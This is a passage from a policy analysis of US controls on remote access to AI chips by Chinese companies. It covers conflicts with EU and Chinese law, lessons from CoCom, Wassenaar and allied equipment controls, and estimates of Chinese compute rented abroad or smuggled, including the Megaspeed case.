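The remote access rule has a somewhat better legal case than the 1982 controls did. The Dutch judge stressed that Sensor's goods did not come from the United States, whereas AI chips are American designs. BIS also cites the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, which fits the protective principle better than a protest against martial law in Poland. But a summary judgment from one Dutch court does not bind anyone today, and the political difference probably matters more. European governments in 1982 wanted the gas and the jobs. No European government seems to have ordered a cloud company to keep serving a Chinese customer, and without such an order the company has good reason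 to follow the US rule to protect its chip supply.

### Laws that pull the other way

The EU's blocking statute, often mentioned as a possible defence, does not seem to prevent a German provider from complying with the remote access rule. This 1996 regulation forbids European companies to comply with particular foreign laws, lets them recover damages, and stops European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws. But it applies only to the laws listed in its annex, which are American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the EAR's chip controls do not appear to be listed.

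The European Commission could propose adding the American rules to the list of foreign laws in the EU's blocking statute, but companies would then have to choose between European fines and American penalties. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in 2021, after Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. It held that the statute can forbid a company to comply with a listed law even if no American authority has ordered it to. However, national courts must consider whether the company would suffer disproportionate losses.

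Data protection is a more immediate obstacle. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company may have another legal ground for the transfer, but the exceptions are narrow and suit occasional transfers better than a monthly report. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

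The regulation protects people, not companies, so a director's passport is personal data, but a corporate customer's name and the number of chips it rents usually are not. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. The protected data might include a customer's trade secrets, and perhaps detailed records of a training run.

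The American CLOUD Act of 2018 offers only limited help. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over stored data in response to a valid warrant, even if the data are abroad. It also lets the United States make agreements under which each side's investigators can send orders directly to providers in the other country. Agreements with Britain and Australia are in force, but they cover only investigations of serious crime and require specific targets. Evading export controls is a serious crime, so the agreements could help in a criminal case about smuggled chips, but BIS could not use them to collect routine reports on customers. American orders under the British agreement also may not target people in Britain.

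China has made the most direct attempt to stop companies from complying with foreign restrictions. The Ministry of Commerce issued rules in January 2021 that cover foreign measures that wrongly restrict a Chinese company's business with a third country. The ministry can order people not to comply with such a measure, and the Chinese company can then sue those who do. A Japanese provider that dropped Tencent because of an American rule would be close to the case the drafters had in mind. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 more generally bans helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without permission, which may make it harder for a Chinese parent company to prove who its owners are.

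These laws matter little to a provider without staff, property or customers in China, because a Chinese court would have nothing to seize. For a company like Siemens or Toyota, which sells a lot there, they could matter as much as American law.

### The German provider's problem

Suppose the German company has a sales office in Shanghai and has promised the start-up 20,000 chips until the end of 2027, in a contract under German law. The order is about 26 times the American threshold, so the company must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or stop most of the service.

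| What the American side wants | Competing duty | Do they clash? | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a licence, or an end to the service | the contract with the start-up | no law requires the service, but the company may owe damages | a licence; a clause that suspends the contract if BIS refuses one |
| a check on the start-up's owners | GDPR | not usually, if the company collects only what it needs | limits on documents and on how long the company keeps them |
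| owners' personal details in a licence application | GDPR limits on transfers | possibly | the start-up sends the details to BIS itself |
| a written promise not to serve Chinese-owned customers | Germany's ban on boycott declarations | depends on the wording | a promise to follow applicable export law |
| refusal of service because of the Chinese parent | China's counter-sanctions rules | yes, for the Shanghai office | a licence; otherwise a choice between markets |

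A licence would solve most of this, because the service could continue and the company would not have to refuse anyone, but BIS would probably attach conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* treats BIS's January 2026 terms for chip sales to China, which include a list of remote users, as a guide to what it may ask for elsewhere. A list of company names should cause few problems under the GDPR. Copies of shareholders' identity documents would be harder to justify, and the easiest solution is for the start-up to send them from Singapore. Reporting to the customer's home government, as Heim and colleagues proposed for close allies, would also keep the documents away from Washington, but Singapore would have to agree.

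If BIS refuses the licence, the start-up may sue in Germany. Under EU rules on contracts, a German court may apply another country's mandatory law if it makes performance illegal in the place where performance is due. Here performance is probably due in Malaysia, so the court could treat the American rule only as a fact, for example as evidence that the company would lose its chip supply if it continued. That fact might or might not excuse the company. A contract clause setting out what happens after an American ban would be much safer, and Latham & Watkins advise companies to add such protections to new contracts and amend old ones. Sensor might have avoided its lawsuit if it had agreed such a clause with its buyer.

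No clause can remove the conflict with Chinese law. If the company suspends the service and cites the American rule, it gives the start-up's parent company evidence for a lawsuit in Shanghai. It could give a commercial reason instead, but BIS may ask why a customer left. The company would then have to give the two governments different explanations or admit to one of them that it was following the other's law.

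## What export-control alliances have managed before

The German company caught between American and Chinese law would be in a stronger position if its own government had agreed to the restriction and enforced it. Western governments have coordinated export controls in this way, with uneven success, since 1949.

### CoCom's lists and vetoes

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* calls it a "gentlemen's understanding". Its members were Japan, the NATO countries except Iceland, and, near the end, Australia. Delegates in Paris agreed on three lists, for arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each government enforced them through its own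 law.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to request an exception, which any other member could veto. By the 1970s, members were making hundreds of requests a year and approving most of them. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study for the US Congress, counted computer requests separately because they were so common. Earlier that decade, Britain won approval to sell two large computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov by accepting safeguards under which Western staff would monitor their use. The worry, much the same as with rented chips today, was that a computer for particle physics can also be used for weapons work.

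The veto could block a particular sale, but it could not keep members committed to controls they no longer supported. During the Korean War they adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members followed. The United States kept a nearly total embargo until 1971. An agreement that singled out Chinese customers of compute providers could lose support in the same way if one large member wanted the business.

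In CoCom's best-known failure, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, lied to the Japanese government about what it was exporting. Between 1982 and 1984 it shipped advanced milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad for making submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The export papers described a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict, and Japan's trade ministry accepted them. CoCom learned of the sale only in late 1985, when a former manager at a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom in Paris, and the ministry's first inquiry found nothing wrong. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

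*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) uses the case to argue for more effective export controls. Some of the weaknesses were already known. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, record that CoCom's members had called for national controls of "equal effectiveness" earlier in the decade, and that a 1983 meeting discussed the Paris office's lack of staff, space and equipment. Japan and the United States restricted the same machines, but this was little use when Japan did not check what was being shipped. A compute agreement would have the same weakness if governments accepted what providers declared about their customers without checking it.

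The members responded in January 1988 by tightening enforcement and shortening the list. They agreed to lift controls on certain less sophisticated computers, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. Congress passed sanctions on both companies that summer, though *The Return of Export Controls* describes them as watered down. The same law set up a process for removing many of the restrictions that only the United States imposed. The shorter list gave officials more time for each remaining item, and a high threshold would do the same for compute contracts.

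When the Soviet bloc collapsed, CoCom's members no longer had a common reason to refuse sales. In 1991 the National Academies proposed that CoCom start approving sales of industrial goods if the buyer accepted end-use conditions the West could verify. The members dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994 instead, though many kept its restrictions in their national laws.

### Wassenaar and the problem of a rented service

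CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree by consensus on a list of arms and a list of dual-use items. Each member decides for itself whether to license an export, and none can veto another's sale. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, treats lists, licensing and compliance as separate parts of an export-control system. Wassenaar coordinates the lists and leaves most licensing and compliance work to national governments.

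Members exchange some information about refusals. If a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years, it is supposed to notify the others within 60 days. Such notices would help governments follow compute customers from one provider to the next, but they would have to arrive much faster, because after 60 days a customer would be two-thirds of the way through a 90-day training run.

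Additions to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block any of them, and new listings have become much harder to agree since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The negotiations are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn who objected to what. However, when the United States and several partners introduced controls on quantum computers and chip-making technology in 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) noted that the relevant regime had not yet adopted them. American law requires BIS to keep trying to get them included.

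Even if Russia stopped objecting, the lists would not cover rented compute. They apply to goods, software and technology, and "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A Chinese company that rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia need not receive any of these, because it sends its own code and data to the machines and gets back the results.

The existing entry for computers also suits AI hardware poorly, because it measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic. That matters for physics simulations, but AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. By this measure, Nvidia's B300 is much slower than the older H100, even though it is much faster at AI work.

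An amendment to the Wassenaar lists would therefore need an entry for AI chips, based on something like total processing performance (TPP), and a second provision for compute supplied as a service. Members could define the supply of compute above a threshold as a transfer, or leave the lists alone and adopt a guideline for national laws, as they did in 2003 when they agreed on common elements for laws on arms brokering, which is also a service. But a guideline also needs consensus, and every member would then have to change its own law. Russia has little reason to agree, since the EU already restricts the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to it. Governments that want to coordinate on compute would do better to copy Wassenaar's refusal notices in a smaller group.

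### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The United States had already turned to a smaller group of countries to control exports of chip-making equipment. When it restricted exports to China in October 2022, companies in Japan and the Netherlands could still sell some of the machines that American companies no longer could. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it.

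Japan's trade ministry added 23 types of equipment to its control list, effective 23 July 2023. From 1 September, a Dutch ministerial regulation required licences for some deposition tools and for the more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines made by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The government issued the regulation under an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted items for public security. Neither rule named China. Japan required licences for all destinations but made them easier to get for 42 friendly ones.

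Each government could therefore act quickly under a law it already had and describe the result as its own policy. A customer-check rule might take longer because it would probably need a different law. The EU article covers exports of items, so the Netherlands could use it for chips leaving the country but probably not for a data centre in Groningen that rents to a Chinese company.

Even the equipment controls left Chinese chipmakers time to stockpile. Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch controls took effect 329 days after. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 46% in the third quarter of 2023, partly because Chinese chipmakers wanted their machines before the rules tightened. If rules on rented compute were delayed by a similar period, a customer could finish three 90-day training runs before losing access.

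The rules also differed in coverage. The United States restricted maintenance by American staff at advanced Chinese factories, while its allies initially restricted servicing much less. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older models of ASML chipmaking machines that the Dutch rule had left out. The Dutch government brought those machines under its own licensing in September 2024, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington. This is an encouraging precedent for compute oversight because an ally's own rule replaced a unilateral American claim.

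Members of Congress still think the allies do too little. Senator Pete Ricketts complained in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American restrictions on equipment "are stronger than those of our close allies and partners". The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) is an attempt to change that. Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office announced the House version on 2 April in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

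The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would ban exports of DUV immersion machines to anywhere in China and tighten restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, about half the time Japan took in 2023. The bill's findings call for working closely with allies to prevent gaps, but if an ally did not adopt the controls in time, Washington would impose the same restrictions on its companies through the foreign direct product rule.

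The Senate Banking Committee's chairman agreed to attach chip bills, including the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that a Democratic senator thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until next year. But Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the negotiated text released that evening included it. Negotiators may have changed the details, including the 150 days.

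The Dutch government is trying to stop the act. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, and sent his trade minister to Washington on 9 December. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, though it thought ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere. Jetten also objects to who decides on export restrictions, and other European governments support him. IO+ notes that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

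ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that putting the controls in a statute would make them almost impossible to change, whereas an administration can change today's controls at will. Allies might welcome that permanence after what happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. But a statute would leave American negotiators with less to offer, because they could not relax a control in return for a Dutch concession.

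The 2023 controls came slowly and were incomplete, but the Dutch and Japanese governments have kept and extended them for three years. A deadline might produce new rules faster, but Washington could lose the goodwill it needs for compute oversight, which would require the allies to supervise their own data centres as well as their exporters.

### The coalition against Russia

Allies moved much faster after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of goods going to Russia, but exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls. A German machine tool made with American software would then need a licence from Berlin but not from Washington.

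South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries. Its companies complained, its government announced stricter controls within days, and Washington agreed in early March to add it. Seoul had reasons to support Ukraine besides the exemption, but the exemption gave it something to show its exporters. According to BIS, the coalition grew to at least 38 countries. BIS also used the coalition to coordinate controls on ordinary commercial goods, identified by their customs codes. American regulations had previously left most of these goods unrestricted.

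The controls raised Russia's costs more than they reduced its supplies. Russian imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield fell sharply at first and then recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that they were only about 10% below their pre-invasion level in the first ten months of 2023. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Russia paid for export-controlled goods from China rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers.

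Much of the trade moved to China and Hong Kong, and some to Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. Coalition governments had no direct authority over traders there, so Washington began to list them individually. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one such action, in which BIS listed 30 organisations as buying for Russia and tightened 52 existing entries. Those entries had addresses in China, India, Turkey and the UAE, but also in Estonia, Finland and Britain, so some traders in coalition countries were evidently breaking the rules too.

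A similar coalition for compute could recruit governments in the same way, with the advantage that a provider can still end a rental after the authorities discover who the customer is. But its rules would not apply to data centres in countries that did not join.

### An exception for countries with equivalent controls

In September 2024 the United States made this kind of exemption a regular part of its export rules. Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes a framework for plurilateral controls, which several countries adopt in parallel outside a formal regime. BIS imposed a worldwide licence requirement on selected quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing technologies, then created an exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries with equivalent controls.

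A country qualifies separately for each item, if BIS decides that its technical specifications for that item "substantially align" with the American ones. Exporters can then send the item there without an American licence, and companies there can send it on to other countries that qualify.

BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows how selective the exception is. Eight countries qualified for at least one item on the first day, and 14 did by 2 December 2024. All 14 qualified for quantum computers. Only Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for every item in the table, including metal 3D printers. Germany and Japan qualified for only some items, and South Korea and Taiwan were not listed.

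The exception is a modest reward for a close ally. BIS presumes that it will approve licences for countries in its Country Group A:1, most of which belong to Wassenaar, even if they have no matching rule. For those countries, the exception mainly saves importers the paperwork and the wait. It is worth more to countries outside the group, because BIS reviews their applications case by case.

The process also depends heavily on BIS. Its regulation, *§ 740.24 Implemented Export Control (IEC)* (2024), refers to a table identified by date instead of listing countries. In April 2025 it still referred to the table of 17 September 2024, although BIS had since posted one with four more countries, which arguably left the new countries' legal position unclear. The exception was still in *15 CFR Part 740*, the relevant part of the American regulations, in August 2026.

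### Adapting the exemptions to compute

An offer to countries that check compute customers could combine the Russia exemption and the IEC exception. It would decide who qualifies as the IEC exception does, and hand the licensing decision to a partner as the Russia exemption does. The offer could have two levels, since some governments will check customers for safety but will not refuse Chinese ones.

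| National rule | American exemption it would earn | What Washington would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Providers identify large customers and their ultimate parents, keep records and report to the national authority, which can inspect and cut off service | no American licence to import chips where one is needed only because of the destination; a provider that relies on the national check has done its due diligence | whether a Chinese-owned customer may have significant compute |
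| The same, plus a national licence for every customer that the American rule covers | also no American licence under § 744.24 for data centres in that country | whether to keep the exemption in place |

To count as equivalent, a national rule would have to apply to every provider with a data centre in the country, whoever owns it. Its threshold could be no higher than the American one, and it would have to count resellers and linked data centres, as the American rule does. Company documents and reporting forms could differ between countries.

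The exemption should follow the data centre's location. A German customer-check rule would not help the German company with its 20,000 chips in Malaysia, because German inspectors cannot enter the building. If Malaysia adopted such a rule, the company could, at the first level, import its next chips without applying to BIS for each order, though it would still need an American licence to keep serving the Singapore start-up with the Chinese parent.

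The first level would offer less to Germany, Finland or Japan, since the November rule does not require a licence to send chips there. It would mainly protect their providers from liability when a proper check missed a hidden owner. The second level would be more attractive. Japan's own authorities would decide whether Tencent could keep renting its 15,000 chips from a Japanese provider, and the provider would deal with one government.

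The exemption would have to come from BIS, because no foreign body can release a company from American law, but BIS wouldn't have to gather all the evidence itself. Officials from two or three partner countries could test a sample of customer files, much as FATF's assessors do with banks, and publish what they found. BIS would then give written reasons for its decision, so that a country it turned down would know what to change.

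BIS would also need a deadline for deciding on the exemption. Under an American law described in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the president was to certify CoCom countries and others cooperating with them whose export controls met certain standards. The United States would then have stopped controlling most exports to those countries. By 1991 it had not certified any. A government that has spent two years passing a customer-check law should not have to wait indefinitely for an answer, so BIS could grant the exemption provisionally if it missed the deadline.

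BIS could limit its risk by setting expiry dates on exemptions. In July 2026, it allowed two AI companies in the UAE to receive advanced chips without licences. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), their authorisation lasts 270 days, until 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts. That may be long enough for a trial with two companies, but an operator planning a new data centre would want one that lasts several years.

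The hardest case is a partner that checks a customer properly and then approves it. The IEC exception compares only technical specifications, so under a similar test for compute, Japan could match the American threshold exactly and still license every Chinese customer. The agreement would therefore need to require a notice like Wassenaar's, sent before the service starts, whenever a partner approves a customer that another has refused. Washington could object, and could withdraw the exemption if such approvals became routine. A demand for a veto over each approval would go beyond what Wassenaar members accept from each other, and Japan might reasonably conclude that its only role was to administer BIS's decisions.

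BIS could probably create both levels by regulation, as it did with the IEC exception, and allied governments can still propose them in comments on the remote access rule. But if the defence bill makes licences for remote access compulsory and does not provide for equivalent national rules, BIS may need another act of Congress before it can exempt anyone.

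## Whether customers and capacity move out of reach

A country that adopts equivalent customer checks can apply them only to customers that stay, and Chinese companies have already shown they can move. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that after Washington tightened its chip controls in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance steadily moved the training of their latest language models to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

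Alibaba and ByteDance went to foreign providers with American-controlled chips. A customer could instead choose a provider whose chips are outside American control, conceal its identity or the size of its order, or use illegally moved chips, and no single rule covers all of these cases.

| Where the customer goes | American customer check proposed in 2024 | Remote access rule | Matching law in the host country |
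|---|---|---|---|
| a foreign provider with controlled chips | only if an American company supplies the capacity | yes, above the threshold | yes |
| a provider with chips outside American control | no | no | yes, if the law covers every kind of chip |
| an arrangement that hides the customer or splits the order | only if the provider's check uncovers it | only if somebody in the supply chain knows or should know | more often, if countries share records |
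| chips moved illegally | no | partly, through the new licences for five countries | only if inspectors notice that chips are missing |

A host country's law is the only one in the table that could cover a Chinese chip in Thailand, because it regulates the data centre whatever chips it uses. BIS has claimed that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere breaks American rules, but that would be hard to enforce against a company that buys nothing American. None of the three can cover a Chinese chip in China.

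Customers could also move to data centres in the United States, which the November rule does not cover. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may even build its own there. The rule could therefore have the odd result of moving Chinese customers from Johor to Texas, although American officials could watch them more easily there.

### How much Chinese companies rent

The often-quoted estimate that Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents of US compute comes from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* King based it on rentals that journalists had uncovered, and treats it as a lower bound that is also the most likely figure if the reports are accurate. King's upper bound is about 9 million. The calculation starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do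 not rent out chips leaves 16 million, subtracting capacity set aside for leading American laboratories leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million. The upper bound includes all the compute that anyone could rent, so it is very weak evidence of how much Chinese companies do rent.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher central figure of 1,026,000, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the totals. The inputs include clusters that Chinese companies have built or reserved in Southeast Asia, rentals elsewhere reported in tender documents and the press, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier probably explains much of the difference from King's figure, which covers only known rentals.

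The largest uncertainty in the simulation is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through Oracle. Oracle is American, so the 2024 proposal might have covered this cluster, depending on which Oracle company signed the contract. A purely American customer check might therefore still have reached some of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Neither estimate is precise, and a customer-check rule that required regular reports would have made both unnecessary. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that gives such figures to the US government.

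Chinese companies can probably use rented compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk also doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in a training run have to exchange data very quickly, but they are in the same building. The link to China mainly carries instructions, training data and the finished model, for which a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also suggest that Chinese companies train large models this way. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

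### Tencent, ByteDance and an intermediary for Alibaba

Tencent has a contract with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200 chips. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the contract covers the equivalent of 37,500 H100s. ByteDance arranged to use a B200 cluster equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, and Nvidia had no objection, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Together the two contracts equal 19% of King's estimate of all Chinese rentals.

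Both arrangements were legal when the companies made them, but they now need licences to continue at anything like this size. It is not publicly known whether the Japanese provider has applied for one or still serves Tencent. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, seemed to expect no protection for existing customers. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that he told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing", and that the next versions of Tencent's models would probably take longer to train.

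Malaysia has more at stake than Japan because Chinese demand was a reason to build there. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud computing investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and projects that depend on AI demand from Chinese firms are now at risk. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new compute in Southeast Asia in contracts of five to seven years. An operator that borrowed against a seven-year contract cannot easily drop the customer after one year, even if it wants to comply.

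Some Chinese companies appear to have used intermediaries. Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Using an intermediary is not illegal in itself, and resellers are common in this business. But a provider that checks only its direct customer may find a local company with local directors and stop there. The remote access rule already covers indirect access. The difficulty is that the provider has to find out who is behind the customer, and it will be reluctant to look very hard if it could lose a large contract as a result.

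The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked organisations that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. These are the customers a denial policy is most meant to stop, and they also have the most reason to hide.

### How many chips smugglers moved to China

No customer check can reach chips already smuggled into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes compute that Chinese customers rent abroad.

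Epoch AI based its estimate of diverted chips on cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, for chips that never arrived and, above all, for undetected cases. Its median assumption was that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a rate drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but the model allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

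The second estimate starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a higher and even less certain figure of 700,000. Combining the two simulations gave 660,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both depend on what investigators and journalists happened to find.

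ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, with a range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. It raised its median estimate for 2025 alone by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, because prosecutors charged people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, in March 2026.

SemiAnalysis claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, which suggests an even larger number. If the figure refers to the power servers draw, it would correspond to roughly 1.2 million H100s, or to B200s with the computing power of 2.1 million H100s. It may also cover most of 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate does not.

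Trade statistics provide some of the evidence for this claim. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of this gap may be innocent, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records only where it goes next, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is counted in China's figure but not in Taiwan's. The prices are harder to explain, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, that would be around 550,000 H100-equivalents.

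In the public trade data, customs codes do not distinguish restricted chips from permitted ones, and the average price includes ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the data "infallible". Still, the figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, which rests on a completely different kind of evidence.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, but American officials suspected that some had gone to China.

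The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

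The first US charges to link Megaspeed directly to diversion came on 8 December 2026. Prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company, of financing purchases of Nvidia-equipped servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging for the servers to be shipped to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). CNA's *Chinese national faces charges in US over illegal Nvidia chip shipments* (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of using his own companies to conceal who the orders were for. The indictment adds him to the Super Micro case, which concerns an alleged scheme involving more than $2.5 billion of servers.

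None of this has been proved at trial. Shao and a former Super Micro sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. A former contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress the week before the indictment that he had seen no evidence of diversion through Megaspeed.

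If the allegations are true, they expose a weakness in relying on compute providers to check customers. A cloud company has a good reason to order tens of thousands of chips, and its customers normally use them remotely, so it is a convenient front for smuggling. If the company is itself smuggling chips, the rule would leave the customer checks to the smuggler. Counting the chips in the building would help more. But more than two years passed between the start of the investigation and charges that named a scheme involving Megaspeed, and by then the first chips would have been well into their useful life.

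The new indictment may also affect the smuggling estimates, because some servers may have been counted twice. Megaspeed and Super Micro account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Epoch AI counted them separately because Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the original Super Micro indictment appeared to be different companies. Any double counting would make the list's total too high, but it would probably have only a modest effect on the 660,000 estimate, since the model already included the possibility that Megaspeed had diverted nothing.

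### Percentages of different totals

These estimates often appear as percentages of "China's compute", but the totals behind the percentages differ. King's 670,000 H100-equivalents would add more than 60% to China's compute, which implies a base of about 1.1 million. That is close to the 1.2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for chips China imported legally or made itself, so King's base apparently leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's "roughly a third" for smuggled chips is a share of a total that includes smuggled chips but not rented ones. ChinaTalk's total includes legally imported, domestic, smuggled and rented chips.

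| Estimate | Quantity in H100-equivalents | Share | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, rented | 670,000 | adds over 60% | about 1.1 million, apparently legal imports and Chinese-made chips |
| ChinaTalk, rented | 1,026,000 | 36% | 2.8 million, all sources |
| Epoch AI, smuggled | 660,000 | about a third | about 1.9 million, all chips physically in China |
| ChinaTalk, smuggled | 452,000 | 16% | 2.8 million, all sources |

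King also writes that ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips would raise China's compute by at least 80%. But that figure would add 56% to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million chips in China, and King's figure of 670,000 would add 37%.

Adding King's rented chips to Epoch AI's figures gives about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, of which rented and smuggled chips make up about a quarter each. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million includes more rented chips and fewer smuggled ones. Rented and smuggled chips together make up about 52% of both totals, so roughly half of the compute available to Chinese companies seems to come from chips they rented abroad or obtained illegally. ChinaTalk's companion article also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The companion article acknowledges a lot of guesswork and says that both articles could be wrong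 in ways that cancel out.

Before BIS intervened, rentals were likely to keep growing. Chan reports that in October the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2027.

### The first three weeks

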